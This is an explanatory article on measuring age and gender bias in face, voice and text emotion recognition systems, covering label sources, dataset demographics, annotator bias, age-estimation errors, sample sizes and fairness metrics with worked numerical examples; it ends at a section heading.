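# Age and gender bias in emotion recognition: how it is measured and how far it can be removed

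## What emotion recognition systems predict, and what a gap between groups means

Emotion recognition systems predict an emotion label or score for a person from an image of their face, a recording of their voice or something they have written. Sentiment analysis is a related but coarser task that only sorts text into positive and negative. Companies have sold both for years, and both often make more mistakes for some age and gender groups than for others.

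Measuring that gap means comparing the number of mistakes in each group. A mistake is a mismatch with a correct answer, and for emotions it is far from obvious where the correct answer comes from. It is also unclear what a system without a gap would look like, because at least three different properties are called neutrality. The groups here are age groups and genders. Most studies record gender as two categories, so their results cover only women and men.

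### What goes in and what comes out

A face system takes in a photograph or video. An everyday example is the in-car camera that monitors the driver for stress, drowsiness or distraction, one of many applications listed in *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (Georgiou, Psiris and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 167 studies. A speech system uses the pitch, loudness and rhythm of a recording, sometimes with a transcript. A call centre might use one to alert a supervisor when a caller sounds angry. A text system has only the words, and shops run them over customer reviews to find out which products annoy people.

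Emotion recognition systems usually output a single label from a fixed list, typically anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise and "neutral". The system computes a score for every label and reports the label with the highest score. *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (Northeastern Global News, 2026) describes an early example from 2005, in which software scored the Mona Lisa as 83% happy, 9% disgusted, 6% fearful and 2% angry. A user shown only the top label would see "happy" but not the other scores.

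Other systems allow several labels at once. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (Cowen, Brooks and colleagues, 2024) used a network trained on ratings of 247,292 video clips. For each of 30 labels, the network predicts the share of raters who would apply that label to a face, so one face can score high on both "joy" and "surprise". Others drop the labels and place the person on two continuous scales, valence (how pleasant the state is) and arousal (how activated it is). These scales easily separate boredom from fury, but they're rather bad at separating fear from anger, since both are unpleasant and activated.

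Even without any difference between groups, a fixed list of emotions forces some errors. Alan Cowen's dissertation, *Mapping the passions* (2019), notes that the facial muscle movements people recognise as awe, embarrassment and contempt most resemble those in the standard expressions of surprise, happiness and disgust, respectively. A system limited to the six standard emotions will therefore tend to label an embarrassed smile as happiness. Jealousy, envy and regret are harder still, because they appear to have no distinctive facial expression, according to *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions*. Conclusions about emotion in text can also depend on the measure used. In *Robust to Which Measure?* (2026), a post on Springer Nature's Research Communities site, the researcher Ryan Sangbaek Kim reports that conclusions drawn from 351,734 written narratives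 did not fully hold when emotion was measured differently.

### Where the correct answers come from

Scoring an emotion recognition system requires examples labelled with emotions. Dataset builders get these labels from acted expressions, observers' judgements or self-reports.

To collect acted expressions, the builder asks people to perform emotions such as anger and uses the instruction as the label. Every participant can perform every emotion, so no group has more angry examples than another. But people who pose an emotion tend to produce what they believe it looks like. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), a review of the evidence on faces, compared posed expressions with the movements people make during actual emotional episodes and found that the two differ, sometimes substantially. *Faking It Isn't Making It* (2025) adds that posed faces are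 exaggerated and that viewers do not perceive many of them as genuinely emotional. Even professional actors do not produce a standard face for each emotion. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021) reports that actors given detailed scenarios covering 13 emotion categories portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate consistency.

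Third-party labels come from observers who look at a face, listen to a clip or read a text and pick the emotion they perceive. Large collections of everyday images usually get their labels this way; Georgiou and colleagues give AffectNet and Aff-Wild2, two widely used face datasets, as examples. Observers can label millions of images, but they often see the face without the situation. In *Context Reconsidered*, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, lead author of the 2019 review, illustrates this problem with a close-up of a woman's face whose emotional meaning changes once the viewer learns that it shows Serena Williams just after beating her sister at the 2008 US Open.

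Self-reports come from the person concerned and are closest to the feeling itself. But people can be in an emotional state without noticing it, and some struggle to put feelings into words. Self-reports are also expensive, and nobody can collect them afterwards for photographs scraped from the web.

No laboratory instrument can currently establish which emotion a person feels. Barrett and colleagues found that bodily measures, such as changes in the autonomic nervous system, do not reliably tell one emotion category from another. Every test of a face against an emotion therefore compares one human judgement with another, and what researchers call accuracy is agreement. If a system scores 80% against observers' labels, it picked the same word as the observers for 80% of the faces, so the score describes apparent emotion.

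Suppose a system matches observers' labels for 80% of younger faces and 65% of older ones. This gap means that the system reproduces observers' judgements less well for older people. It does not show whether the system is also worse at identifying what older people feel. Closing the gap might even make the system worse at identifying those feelings. If observers misread older faces, perhaps because of stereotypes, a system that matched their labels perfectly would misread those faces in the same way.

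The difference between the expression a person shows and what they feel matters more for some uses than others. In 2020, a Canon subsidiary fitted its Beijing office with doors that opened when someone smiled, according to Northeastern Global News. Agreement with observers is the right test for such a door, because it only has to detect a visible smile. A car that should react to a stressed driver has to detect the driver's actual state. Georgiou and colleagues reserve "facial expression recognition" for the displayed expression and use "facial affect recognition" for attempts to infer the hidden state behind it, which usually draw on other signals and context.

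### How strongly a face indicates a feeling

In a 2019 review, Barrett and colleagues tested what they call the common view, that each emotion has its own facial expression and can be read from the face. For this to be true, the expression must be reliable (people who are angry usually scowl) and specific (people who are not angry rarely scowl). Both patterns must also hold across situations and cultures.

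The review found weak evidence for reliability. It draws on a meta-analysis of 47 studies with 3,599 participants, in which the predicted expression appeared in about 19% of emotional episodes and its intensity correlated at 0.32 with measures of the emotion. Both figures are better than chance, but a system that relied only on scowls to detect anger would miss most cases.

There was hardly any evidence on specificity to review, because most studies never reported how often an expression appears without its emotion. This is arguably the more serious problem for anyone building a recognition system, since the system has to infer the emotion from the face. The Duchenne smile, which wrinkles the corners of the eyes, has a reputation as the mark of real happiness. In two field studies of judo fighters who had just won their matches, 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 produced one, and whether a fighter was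 interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than how happy the fighter reported being. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the meaning of a facial expression varies with context, and that it is "premature to use this technology to reach conclusions about what people feel".

The main reply, *Mapping the Passions* (Cowen, Sauter and colleagues, 2019), appeared in the same journal issue. It accepts that the six standard expressions do poorly but disputes generalizing from them to faces as a whole. People distinguish dozens of emotions, often in blends, and express them with the body and voice as well as the face. If a film clip meant to cause fear causes awe in half the audience, the lack of fearful faces is evidence against the six-emotion model, not evidence that faces reveal little about emotion. According to Cowen's dissertation of the same title, six emotions, or valence and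 arousal, capture at most 30% of the variation in the emotional experiences people reliably report.

In 2024, Cowen and colleagues published the large test called for in this reply. Participants recorded 45,231 facial reactions to 2,185 short videos and reported what they felt, choosing from 34 emotions. The researchers then tried to use viewers' faces to predict the average feeling each video evoked. When they averaged the faces over many viewers, predictions correlated with reports at 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan, after a correction for sampling error. With a single viewer's recording, the correlations fell to 0.26 and 0.14. Even these figures may be too high, because participants were told to "use your face expressively" and several of the researchers, including Cowen, work at Hume AI, which sells emotion recognition.

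Researchers have also disagreed about what the older evidence shows. Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, found an average co-occurrence of 0.13 for complete expressions and 0.23 when partial expressions were included. The correlation between the intensity of the feeling and that of the expression was 0.30. They concluded that the six emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted expressions. Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. They reported that the association is larger than 76% of the effects in earlier meta-analyses across personality and social psychology, and that it would have been larger if Durán and Fernández-Dols had not excluded certain studies.

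Both readings can be right. A correlation of 0.30 is large for psychology, and it also means that the intensity of the expression accounts for about 9% of the variation in the intensity of the feeling. Which reading matters more depends on the use. A studio that films a thousand people watching a trailer can work with averages, and the reply's side has a good case there. A system in a car or a job interview has to judge one face at a time, and there the sceptics seem to have the stronger argument, based on figures that their opponents' own study supports.

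Northeastern Global News, the news site of Barrett's university, reports that machine learning has not settled the dispute as of late November 2026. Newer work has strengthened the case that people in different cultures see similar things in a face. *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* (2024) found a high degree of similarity in meaning for 21 of 28 dimensions of facial expression. Because this evidence is about perceivers, it makes observers' labels look more consistent but does not bring them closer to what the person in the picture felt.

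Cowen and colleagues found that a model fitted in the United States did worse on Japanese viewers, and a model fitted in Japan did worse on American viewers. Most of the loss disappeared once they adjusted for how intensely each population moved its face. The same could happen between women and men or between young and old. If one group shows its feelings less, a system tuned on the other group will miss more of those feelings, even if the labels are perfect.

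### What "neutral" can mean

People who ask for a neutral system may be asking for any of these properties:

- Equal error rates. The system misses an emotion equally often in each group, and raises false alarms equally often.
- Equal label frequencies. The system gives each group a particular label, say "angry", equally often.
- No change under a swap. The prediction stays the same when only the person's gender or age changes and everything else stays put.

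An imaginary shop uses a system that flags angry customer emails. Raters have read 100 emails from men and 100 from women and marked the angry ones.

| | Angry, according to raters | Angry emails flagged | Other emails flagged | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 emails from men | 40 | 32 | 6 | 38 |
| 100 emails from women | 20 | 16 | 8 | 24 |

The system catches 80% of the angry emails from each group and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, so its error rates are equal, but it flags 38 emails from men and 24 from women. If the shop required 31 flags for each group, at least 9 angry emails from men would go unflagged, and at least 11 of the flagged emails from women would be ones that the raters did not find angry. Whenever an emotion is more common in one group according to the raters' labels, a system that does better than guessing cannot have both equal error rates and equal label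 frequencies.

The choice between equal error rates and equal label frequencies depends largely on how far one trusts the labels. Equal error rates are measured on the assumption that the raters were right to label twice as many of the men's emails as angry. If the raters tend to see anger in whatever a man writes, a system that reproduces their bias still passes. Requiring equal label frequencies avoids that problem but assumes that the groups should come out the same, which is wrong if the men really were angrier.

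The swap test needs no labels. A tester changes "as a mother" to "as a father" in an email and checks whether the flag changes. The table can't show the result, because the system might flag some emails only in the "mother" version and others only in the "father" version, leaving the totals the same. Passing the test also doesn't guarantee equal error rates. A system that ignores every gendered word can still do worse for women if they phrase their complaints in ways that were rare in its training data. The swap is hard to carry out for faces and voices, since someone has to synthesise the altered version, and the alteration may change more than gender or age.

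These properties are unrelated to the label "neutral" in a system's list of outputs, the neutral class, which means that a person shows no particular emotion. A model is group-neutral if it meets a stated criterion across groups, and the criterion needs to be named every time. A face system that outputs "neutral" for everybody never detects an emotion, yet it is group-neutral in all three ways. Its error rate for each emotion is the same in every group, it gives each label equally often to every group, and its answer never changes under a swap.

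## Building a test set: who is in it, who labelled it, and how age and gender are known

To compare error rates between groups, an auditor needs a test set in which every example has an emotion label and the person's age and gender are known. Ready-made datasets rarely offer all of this. Most include few older people, and many do not record age. The people who labelled the emotions may also have misjudged one group more often than another.

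### Who is in the data

Saakyan, Hakobyan and Drimalla (2021), in *Representational bias in expression and annotation of emotions in audiovisual databases*, examined 130 collections of emotional faces and voices published between 1996 and 2020. Of these, 94 stated how many women and men took part, and the typical split was close to even. But only 49 stated an age range, which ran on average from 20 to 45. White people were the majority in 84% of the datasets that included them.

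Datasets probably cover older people even less well than the survey suggests, because Saakyan and colleagues mostly had only each dataset's age range. They counted a dataset as including seniors if its range reached 65, even if only one participant was that old.

Pahl, Rieger and colleagues (2022), in *Female, white, 27?*, examined the people in ten video datasets. Women and men appear in almost equal numbers of frames, but 71% of the frames show someone between 20 and 30. Most of the people under 22 are women and most of those over 34 are men, so an auditor who compares women with men in these videos also compares younger people with older ones.

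Datasets of photographs from the web also include few children and older people. *Faces of Fairness* (Hosseini, Fard and Mahoor, 2025) used software to estimate the age of everyone in four widely used face datasets, AffectNet, ExpW, Fer2013 and RAF-DB. The software put more than 98% of the roughly 428,000 images between 16 and 53, 1.0% over 54, and 0.3% at 15 or under. Women over 54 account for about 0.1%, or a few hundred images.

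A dataset can include plenty of women and men and still link gender to emotion. If most of the women smile and most of the angry people are men, a model may learn to use gender as a clue. Hosseini and colleagues score such links with seven measures. The simplest, which they call Wasserstein distance (WD), takes the share of each label among women, subtracts its share among men, and averages the seven differences, ignoring their signs:

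WD = 1/7 × Σ |p(label | woman) − p(label | man)|

The table applies this formula to their figures for all four datasets together. Happy women appear in 20.0% of all images and women in 37.8%, so 52.9% of the images of women show a happy woman.

| Label | Women | Men | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 23.0% | 30.6% | 7.6 |
| Happy | 52.9% | 35.1% | 17.8 |
| Sad | 9.0% | 11.3% | 2.3 |
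| Surprise | 6.3% | 6.1% | 0.2 |
| Fear | 2.9% | 3.1% | 0.2 |
| Disgust | 1.6% | 2.6% | 1.0 |
| Anger | 3.7% | 10.6% | 6.9 |

The differences add up to 36.0 points, and dividing by seven gives a score of 5.1%. The table is more useful to an auditor than this score because it shows that men's images are almost three times as likely as women's to have the label "anger". The score is low partly because rare labels such as fear count as much in the average as common ones. It also can't rise above 2/7, or 29%, even if women and men have no label in common, although Hosseini and colleagues describe all their scores as running from 0 to 100%.

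The overall bias scores, which range from 27.9% for Fer2013 to 30.4% for AffectNet, should be read with even more caution. One component is meant to measure how much knowing a person's gender reduces the uncertainty about their label. The printed formula gives less than 6% when applied to the shares in the table, but the paper reports more than 60% for each of the four datasets.

Auditors who test emotion recognition on older faces usually use a dataset called FACES. In *Bridging the gap in FER*, Gaya-Morey, Sanchez-Perez and colleagues (2025) looked for datasets of frontal still photographs taken under controlled conditions. They found four suitable datasets for children and five for adults under 60, but only FACES for people over 60. The main alternative, Lifespan, had 12 angry older faces, 9 sad ones and none showing fear or disgust. FACES has 114 photographs of older people for each of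 six labels, but none for surprise.

This reliance on one dataset has two drawbacks. FACES contains only 57 older people, so when several audits find the same gap, it may come from peculiarities of those 57 faces. The expressions are also posed. *Facial age affects emotional expression decoding* (Fölster, Hess and Werheid, 2014), a review of psychological studies, reports that older adults were worse than younger ones at posing expressions on instruction, but that most studies of spontaneous expressions found them just as expressive. A system may therefore do badly on the older faces in FACES partly because their expressions are less well posed.

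### How auditors know age and gender

Ideally, participants state their own age and gender. If they do not, someone has to guess. Pahl and colleagues had four people watch the videos and estimate whatever was missing. The four agreed on all but one person's gender. Their age estimates differed more, so the researchers averaged them and sorted people into ten-year groups.

For hundreds of thousands of web images, the only practical way to label age and gender is with a model. Common choices are MiVOLO, which estimates age in years from the face and body, and FairFace and DeepFace, which use only the face. In *Beyond Specialization*, Kuprashevich, Alekseenko and Tolstykh (2024) tested an improved version of MiVOLO on LAGENDA, a set of everyday photographs. The model got the gender right for 98.0% of people, and its age estimates differed from LAGENDA's age labels, which are guesses by human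 annotators, by 3.65 years on average.

Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, tested FairFace before using it to audit image generators. FairFace got the gender right for 97% of faces. It chose the correct age group for 86% of the photographs in FACES, but for only 73% on average across three datasets, two of which include children. Hosseini and colleagues used DeepFace but give no error rate for it.

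MiVOLO's age estimates were off by less than four years on average, but about a quarter were off by more than five. An error that large can move a 63-year-old out of the over-60 group. The effect on an audit depends on which people are put in the wrong group.

Suppose a system correctly identifies the emotion on 80% of younger faces and 65% of older ones, a gap of 15 points. The test set has 9,000 younger and 1,000 older people, and an age estimator assigns a random 10% of each group to the wrong one.

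| | Really younger | Really older | System correct | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled younger | 8,100 | 100 | 6,545 | 79.8% |
| Labelled older | 900 | 900 | 1,305 | 72.5% |

Half of the people labelled older are really younger, and the measured gap is only 7.3 points. With 5,000 people in each group, it would have been 12 points. For random errors, the general rule is:

measured gap = true gap × (share of the "older" group that is really older + share of the "younger" group that is really younger − 1)

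The estimator's errors therefore distort measured accuracy most when one group is rare, as older people are in nearly every emotion dataset. In the example, the estimator is equally unreliable for both groups, yet it changes the older group's accuracy by 7.5 points and the younger group's by 0.2. This counts against Hosseini and colleagues' argument that using DeepFace throughout keeps their comparisons valid because its errors affect all groups equally.

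Errors in age labels are not quite random. Wei and colleagues found that FairFace mostly confuses neighbouring age groups, so it is much more likely to place a 58-year-old in the over-60 group than a 25-year-old. If the emotion recognition system is about as inaccurate for 58-year-olds as for 62-year-olds, the measured gap shrinks less than the rule predicts.

Errors that depend on the person's expression are more dangerous, because they can create a gap where there is none. Fölster and colleagues report that human observers make such errors, judging happy faces as younger and fearful faces as older than faces with other expressions. A model trained on human age guesses could learn to do the same.

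A hypothetical system recognises 90% of happy faces and 60% of angry ones, whatever the person's age. The test set has 1,000 younger and 1,000 older people, and half of each group is happy and half angry, so the true accuracy is 75% for both groups. However, the age estimator mislabels 20% of the happy older people as younger and 20% of the angry younger people as older. The group labelled "older" then contains 400 happy and 600 angry faces. The system scores 72% on this group and 78% on the group labelled "younger", so the auditor reports a 6-point gap that does not exist.

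Comparing the groups one emotion at a time reveals this mistake, since the system recognises 90% of the happy faces in each group. The comparison can still mislead if the age estimator gives higher ages to people with faint smiles than to people with broad ones. The "older" group will then contain more faint smiles, which are harder to recognise, and the system will seem worse at detecting happiness in older people.

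Wei and colleagues tested FairFace on 4,000 computer-generated faces per emotion. It recognised gender almost perfectly for all six emotions, and its age errors were small and similar across them. But generated faces may be easier to classify than blurry photographs. An auditor can run a similar check on real faces by comparing estimated ages with known ages, separately for each emotion.

### Whether observers label every group equally well

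Even if the auditor knows everyone's exact age and gender, the emotion labels may be less accurate for one group, because observers may judge a person's emotion differently depending on how old they look and whether they look like a man or a woman.

The classic experiment on gender is less solid than its fame suggests. Condry and Condry (1976), in *Sex Differences*, had 204 people rate the same baby's reactions to four stimuli, including a teddy bear and a jack-in-the-box. They told half the raters that the baby was a boy and half that it was a girl. The raters perceived different emotions depending on which sex they were told, such as anger in a crying "boy" and fear in a crying "girl".

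Attempts to reproduce Condry and Condry's result have mostly failed. Steuer and colleagues found in 2010 that the gender label made no difference to the ratings, and Miller did not find in 2019 that people saw boys as angry and girls as fearful. *Can gender categorization influence the perception of animated virtual humans?* (2022) repeated the experiment with an animated baby. This time gender stereotypes influenced what people perceived, according to PsyPost's *study on virtual babies shows gender stereotypes can influence emotional perceptions*.

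Evidence from the datasets themselves is more relevant to an audit. In *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition*, Chen and Joo (2021) asked whether annotators give women and men the same label for the same facial movements. They used software to detect the two movements that define a smile, raised cheeks and pulled-up lip corners. Among AffectNet faces with both movements, annotators had labelled 86.0% of the women "happy" but only 77.8% of the men. The difference was 7 percentage points in ExpW and 10 in RAF-DB. After a similar adjustment for facial movements, annotators were more likely to label men "angry". They were also more likely to label younger people "happy" than older people, although the size of this effect varied and the datasets contained few older people.

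Chen and Joo conclude that the annotators were biased. They had checked their software against 24,600 expert-coded images and found it equally accurate for women and men, so they attributed any remaining difference to the labels.

This reasoning is flawed because software that is equally accurate for women and men can still produce a difference if women smile more often. Suppose women smile in 50% of the photographs and men in 35%, and the software is right 89% of the time for both, which is close to its measured accuracy for lip corners. Of 1,000 women, it detects 445 real smiles and 55 false ones, so 89% of the detected smiles are real. Of 1,000 men, it detects about 312 real smiles and 72 false ones, so 81% are real. So even annotators who labelled every face correctly would appear to favour women by 8 percentage points.

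The same effect could explain why Chen and Joo found no significant difference in two laboratory datasets, where women and men pose smiles about equally often. Chen and Joo instead attribute this to the experts who vet laboratory images. Each dataset also has only about 1,000 photographs, so they could easily have missed a difference of a few points.

Some annotator bias is still likely. Chen and Joo cite psychological research in which observers rated women as happier than men even when their smiles were equally intense. But the difference of 7 to 10 points probably overestimates this bias. Models learn the difference, whatever its cause. A network that Chen and Joo trained on ExpW labelled 39.2% of women and 33.4% of men as happy in a test set where 36.3% of each group were happy.

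Audits in which models supply all the labels raise a similar question. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026) reports that men are overrepresented in "anger" and women in "happiness" in a huge collection of web images, where software estimated both gender and emotion. The images may really differ in this way, but software trained on biased labels would find the same pattern even if they did not.

In a cleaner experiment on age, reviewed by Fölster and colleagues, researchers digitally put identical expressions on six younger and six older faces and showed them to 65 young adults. The observers rated the older faces lower on the emotion shown and higher on emotions that were not shown. Because the expressions were identical, the difference cannot be explained by older people posing them less well.

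Fölster and colleagues suggest that wrinkles and folds are part of the explanation, because they can look like traces of an expression. Drooping corners of the mouth, for instance, look sad. Stereotypes may also contribute. *Age-Related Response Bias in the Decoding of Sad Facial Expressions* notes that people rate older adults as less hopeful and happy, which could make observers quicker to see sadness in an older face.

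Results for spontaneous expressions are mixed. In one study, observers recognised happiness and disgust better in younger people but sadness better in older people. We would expect this if observers were too ready to see sadness in older faces, because they would then recognise it more often in older people who are sad but also mistakenly see it more often in those who are not.

Hiring older annotators may not solve the problem, since most of the reviewed studies found that people are no better at reading faces of their own age. It would still help to know who the annotators were. Of the 130 datasets in the survey by Saakyan and colleagues, only 9 reported the annotators' age range and 18 their gender.

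Biased labels can hide a gap completely. Suppose observers decide whether a face is sad, and they are right about 90% of younger people and 75% of older ones. A model agrees with the observers on 80% of faces in each group, so its measured accuracy is equal. If its disagreements are unrelated to the observers' mistakes, it is right whenever it agrees with a correct label or disagrees with a wrong one:

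- Younger people: 0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 74%
- Older people: 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 65%

The audit finds no gap, but the model is wrong about 26% of younger people and 35% of older ones. A model trained on similar labels will probably repeat many of the observers' mistakes, which makes the hidden gap larger. More labels from the same observers would not reveal the gap. The auditor needs at least some examples labelled another way, such as by the person's own report.

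### How many examples a 5-point gap requires

Small test sets produce gaps by chance and miss real ones. A standard formula gives the number of examples needed in each group:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the accuracies in the two groups. The factor 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real gap and a 5% risk of reporting one when none exists. For accuracies of 80% and 75%, n is about 1,090. It falls to about 680 for 90% and 85% and rises to about 1,530 for 60% and 55%.

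These numbers apply to every cell the auditor wants to compare. To find out whether a system misses anger more often in older women than in younger women, the auditor needs about 1,090 angry women in each age group. Three age groups, two genders and seven emotion labels make 42 cells, which together need about 46,000 examples.

Existing datasets contain far too few older faces to detect a five-point accuracy gap reliably. The test set assembled by Gaya-Morey and colleagues lets an auditor compare 114 older faces per emotion with about 500 faces of younger adults. If the true accuracies are 80% and 75%, the comparison has only about a 20% chance of detecting the difference. The gap would have to be about 13 points to give an 80% chance of detection. An audit on FACES that finds no significant difference for a single emotion is therefore weak evidence that the system treats older people equally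 well.

The formula also requires every example to show a different person. Several pictures of one person provide less information than the same number of pictures of different people, because a system that misreads a face once will often misread it again. With m pictures per person and a correlation of ρ between the results for the same person, n pictures provide as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. For each emotion, FACES has two pictures of each of 57 older people. At a correlation of 0.5, these 114 pictures are equivalent to 76 independent ones.

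Video makes this much worse. When Pahl and colleagues tested one system, their group aged 65 to 74 had 7,245 frames, all of the same person. Assuming the same correlation, those frames carry about as much information as two independent pictures.

Testing many cells requires even more examples. An auditor who checks seven emotions, each at a 5% risk of a false alarm, has about a 30% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent. Dividing the 5% by seven keeps the overall risk at 5% or less, but raises the number of examples needed per group from 1,090 to about 1,730.

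Using estimated ages means an auditor needs more examples, because errors in the estimates shrink the measured gap between groups, and the number of examples needed to detect the gap grows with the square of that shrinkage. In the earlier example with 9,000 younger and 1,000 older people, random errors cut the gap roughly in half, so the auditor would need about four times as many examples. For rare groups, it may be cheaper to recruit a few hundred people who state their own age than to estimate the ages of thousands of others.

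## Computing the gap: accuracy, F1 and error rates by group

An auditor can run the system on a labelled test set, count its mistakes in each group, and calculate many scores from those counts. A system can have a large gap between groups on one score and none on another, so the choice of score can determine whether it passes.

### One question per emotion

Most fairness measures assume a yes-or-no prediction, such as whether someone will repay a loan. To apply them to a system that picks one of seven emotions, auditors use a method called one-against-the-rest, which splits the output into seven yes-or-no questions, such as "angry or not" and "happy or not". Hosseini and colleagues use this method for faces, and *Multiclass Fairness Analysis of Qwen2-Audio in Speech Emotion Recognition* (D'Asaro, Márquez Villacís and colleagues, 2026) uses it for speech.

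For the anger question, every face lands in one of four cells:

- A true positive (TP) is an angry face that the system labels "angry".
- A false negative (FN) is an angry face that gets another label.
- A false positive (FP), or false alarm, is a face without anger that the system labels "angry".
- A true negative (TN) is a face without anger that gets another label.

Suppose the raters see sadness in a face and the system labels it fear. This is a false negative for sadness and a false positive for fear, but a true negative for anger, because neither the raters nor the system chose anger. A system's accuracy at judging whether a face is angry is therefore usually higher than its accuracy at picking the right label out of seven, and an auditor has to state which of the two is being reported.

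Systems that allow several labels at once also need a cut-off. *Emo-bias* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) counts an emotion as predicted if its score exceeds one divided by the number of emotions. In a constructed example from *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026), lowering the cut-off from 0.57 to 0.28 raised the share of real cases found from 78% to 95% but lowered the share of alarms that were correct from 70% to 35%. An audit should therefore use the same cut-off that the system uses in practice.

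### The scores for one emotion

A hypothetical test set has 1,000 younger faces, 200 of them angry, and 100 older faces, 20 of them angry. Among the younger faces, the system finds 160 of the angry ones and raises 40 false alarms. Among the older faces, it finds 16 and raises 12 false alarms.

| Score | Formula | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | (TP + FN) / all | 20% | 20% |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all | 92% | 84% |
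| True-positive rate (TPR) | TP / (TP + FN) | 80% | 80% |
| False-positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | 5% | 15% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 80% | 57% |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Label frequency | (TP + FP) / all | 20% | 28% |

The true-positive rate, also called recall or sensitivity, is the share of angry faces that the system labels angry. Precision is the share of its "angry" labels that are right. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low if either is low.

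All the gaps in this table come from false alarms. The system is just as good at finding anger in older faces as in younger ones, but an older person who isn't angry is three times as likely as a younger one to get the label "angry". On older faces, 43% of the "angry" labels are wrong.

Accuracy makes the problem look smaller than it is. A system that never labels a face angry would score 80% in both groups, so the 84% for older faces is only 4 points better than no anger detection. Accuracy is even less informative for rarer emotions. In another example by Baygin and colleagues, only 1% of cases are positive. A rule that labels every case negative is 99% accurate, while a model that finds 80% of the positive cases is 95% accurate.

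The fairness criteria compare these scores across groups:

- Demographic parity requires equal label frequencies: P(labelled angry | younger) = P(labelled angry | older). The system misses this by 8 points.
- Equal opportunity requires equal true-positive rates: P(labelled angry | angry, younger) = P(labelled angry | angry, older). The system meets it exactly.
- Equalised odds requires equal true-positive rates and equal false-positive rates. The system fails, because its false-positive rates differ by 10 points.

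Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced equal opportunity and equalised odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. They intended equal opportunity for cases where the positive label is an advantage, such as getting a loan. Under this criterion, people who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group.

An emotion label often doesn't benefit the person who receives it. If a car offers a break to stressed drivers, the main harm is missing a stressed driver, so equal opportunity is a sensible test. If a security system flags angry faces, it mostly harms people wrongly labelled angry. The system in the example passes equal opportunity but would still send guards to calm older visitors at three times the rate of calm younger ones. When a label can hurt people, an audit also needs at least the false-positive rates.

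Hosseini and colleagues add a criterion called treatment equality, which compares the ratio of missed cases to false alarms across groups. Their formula uses rates, which gives 20/5 = 4 for younger faces and 20/15 = 1.3 for older ones, so the balance between the two kinds of mistake differs by group. The ratio is of little use on its own, because a system that made both kinds of mistake twice as often for older people would still pass.

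All these criteria depend only on each person's group, true label and predicted label. Hardt and colleagues call such measures oblivious. An auditor can compute them even when a company keeps the workings of its system secret, but can't tell from the counts what causes a gap. A system that mistakes wrinkles for frowns could produce the same counts as one that fails on badly lit photographs, if those photographs happen to show more older people.

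### How often a group gets a label

A group's label frequency follows from its base rate and its error rates. If a share b of the faces is angry, the system correctly labels b × TPR of all faces "angry" and wrongly labels another (1 − b) × FPR. Together:

label frequency = b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR

For the older faces, this gives 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.15 = 28%, as in the table.

If two groups have the same error rates, subtracting one group's equation from the other's leaves:

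difference in label frequency = difference in base rate × (TPR − FPR)

For the shop that flags angry emails, the difference is 0.20 × (0.80 − 0.10) = 14 points, or 38 flagged emails versus 24. The difference is zero only if the base rates are equal or if TPR = FPR, meaning the system is no better than guessing. Equalised odds and demographic parity therefore conflict whenever base rates differ.

Hardt and colleagues regard demographic parity as the worse of these two criteria. Even a perfectly accurate system would violate it whenever base rates differ, and a system can satisfy it while being accurate for only one group. Suppose a system treats younger faces as in the example but labels a random 20% of older faces "angry". Both groups then get the label equally often, although the system has learned nothing about anger in older people. Hardt and colleagues note that this can happen when a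 group has little training data, and most emotion datasets have little data on older people. Demographic parity still has the advantage that biased raters can't distort it.

### What an accuracy gap can and cannot show

Accuracy is the average of the true-positive rates of all classes, weighted by how common each class is:

accuracy = b₁ × TPR₁ + b₂ × TPR₂ + … + bₖ × TPRₖ

The anger question has two classes, "angry" and "not angry", and the true-positive rate for "not angry" is 1 − FPR. Weighting each class's true-positive rate by its share of the older faces gives an accuracy of 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.85 = 84%.

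Because of these weights, two groups can differ in accuracy even if the system recognises each emotion equally well in both. Suppose a system recognises 90% of happy faces and 60% of all others, regardless of gender. In the four datasets that Hosseini and colleagues examined, 52.9% of women's faces and 35.1% of men's are happy, so the system's accuracy would be 75.9% for women and 70.5% for men. This gap of about 5 points arises only because happy faces are more common among the women, but an auditor who reports nothing else would conclude that the system reads women better.

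If both groups have the same mix of emotions, the accuracy gap is the average of the gaps for each emotion (the class gaps), weighted by how common each emotion is. Class gaps that favour different groups partly cancel, so the accuracy gap can be smaller than the weighted mean size of the class gaps, but never larger. In the example, the class gaps are 0 points for "angry" and 10 for "not angry". Their weighted mean is 0.20 × 0 + 0.80 × 10 = 8 points, which equals the accuracy gap. The plain mean is only 5 points, so the limit is guaranteed for the plain mean only if all classes are equally common.

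Readers can also use the identity to check published results. Actors in laboratory datasets usually perform every emotion equally often, so if a study of such a dataset reports an accuracy gap much larger than its mean class gap, it contains an error. Accuracy must also lie between the lowest and the highest true-positive rate of any class. Baygin and colleagues give the example of a report with 95% accuracy, a true-positive rate of 90% and a true-negative rate of 92%, which no set of predictions can produce. Small deviations can occur without an error, because many studies split their data into several parts, test on each and average the scores, and such averages need not satisfy the identity exactly.

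### How the base rate changes F1

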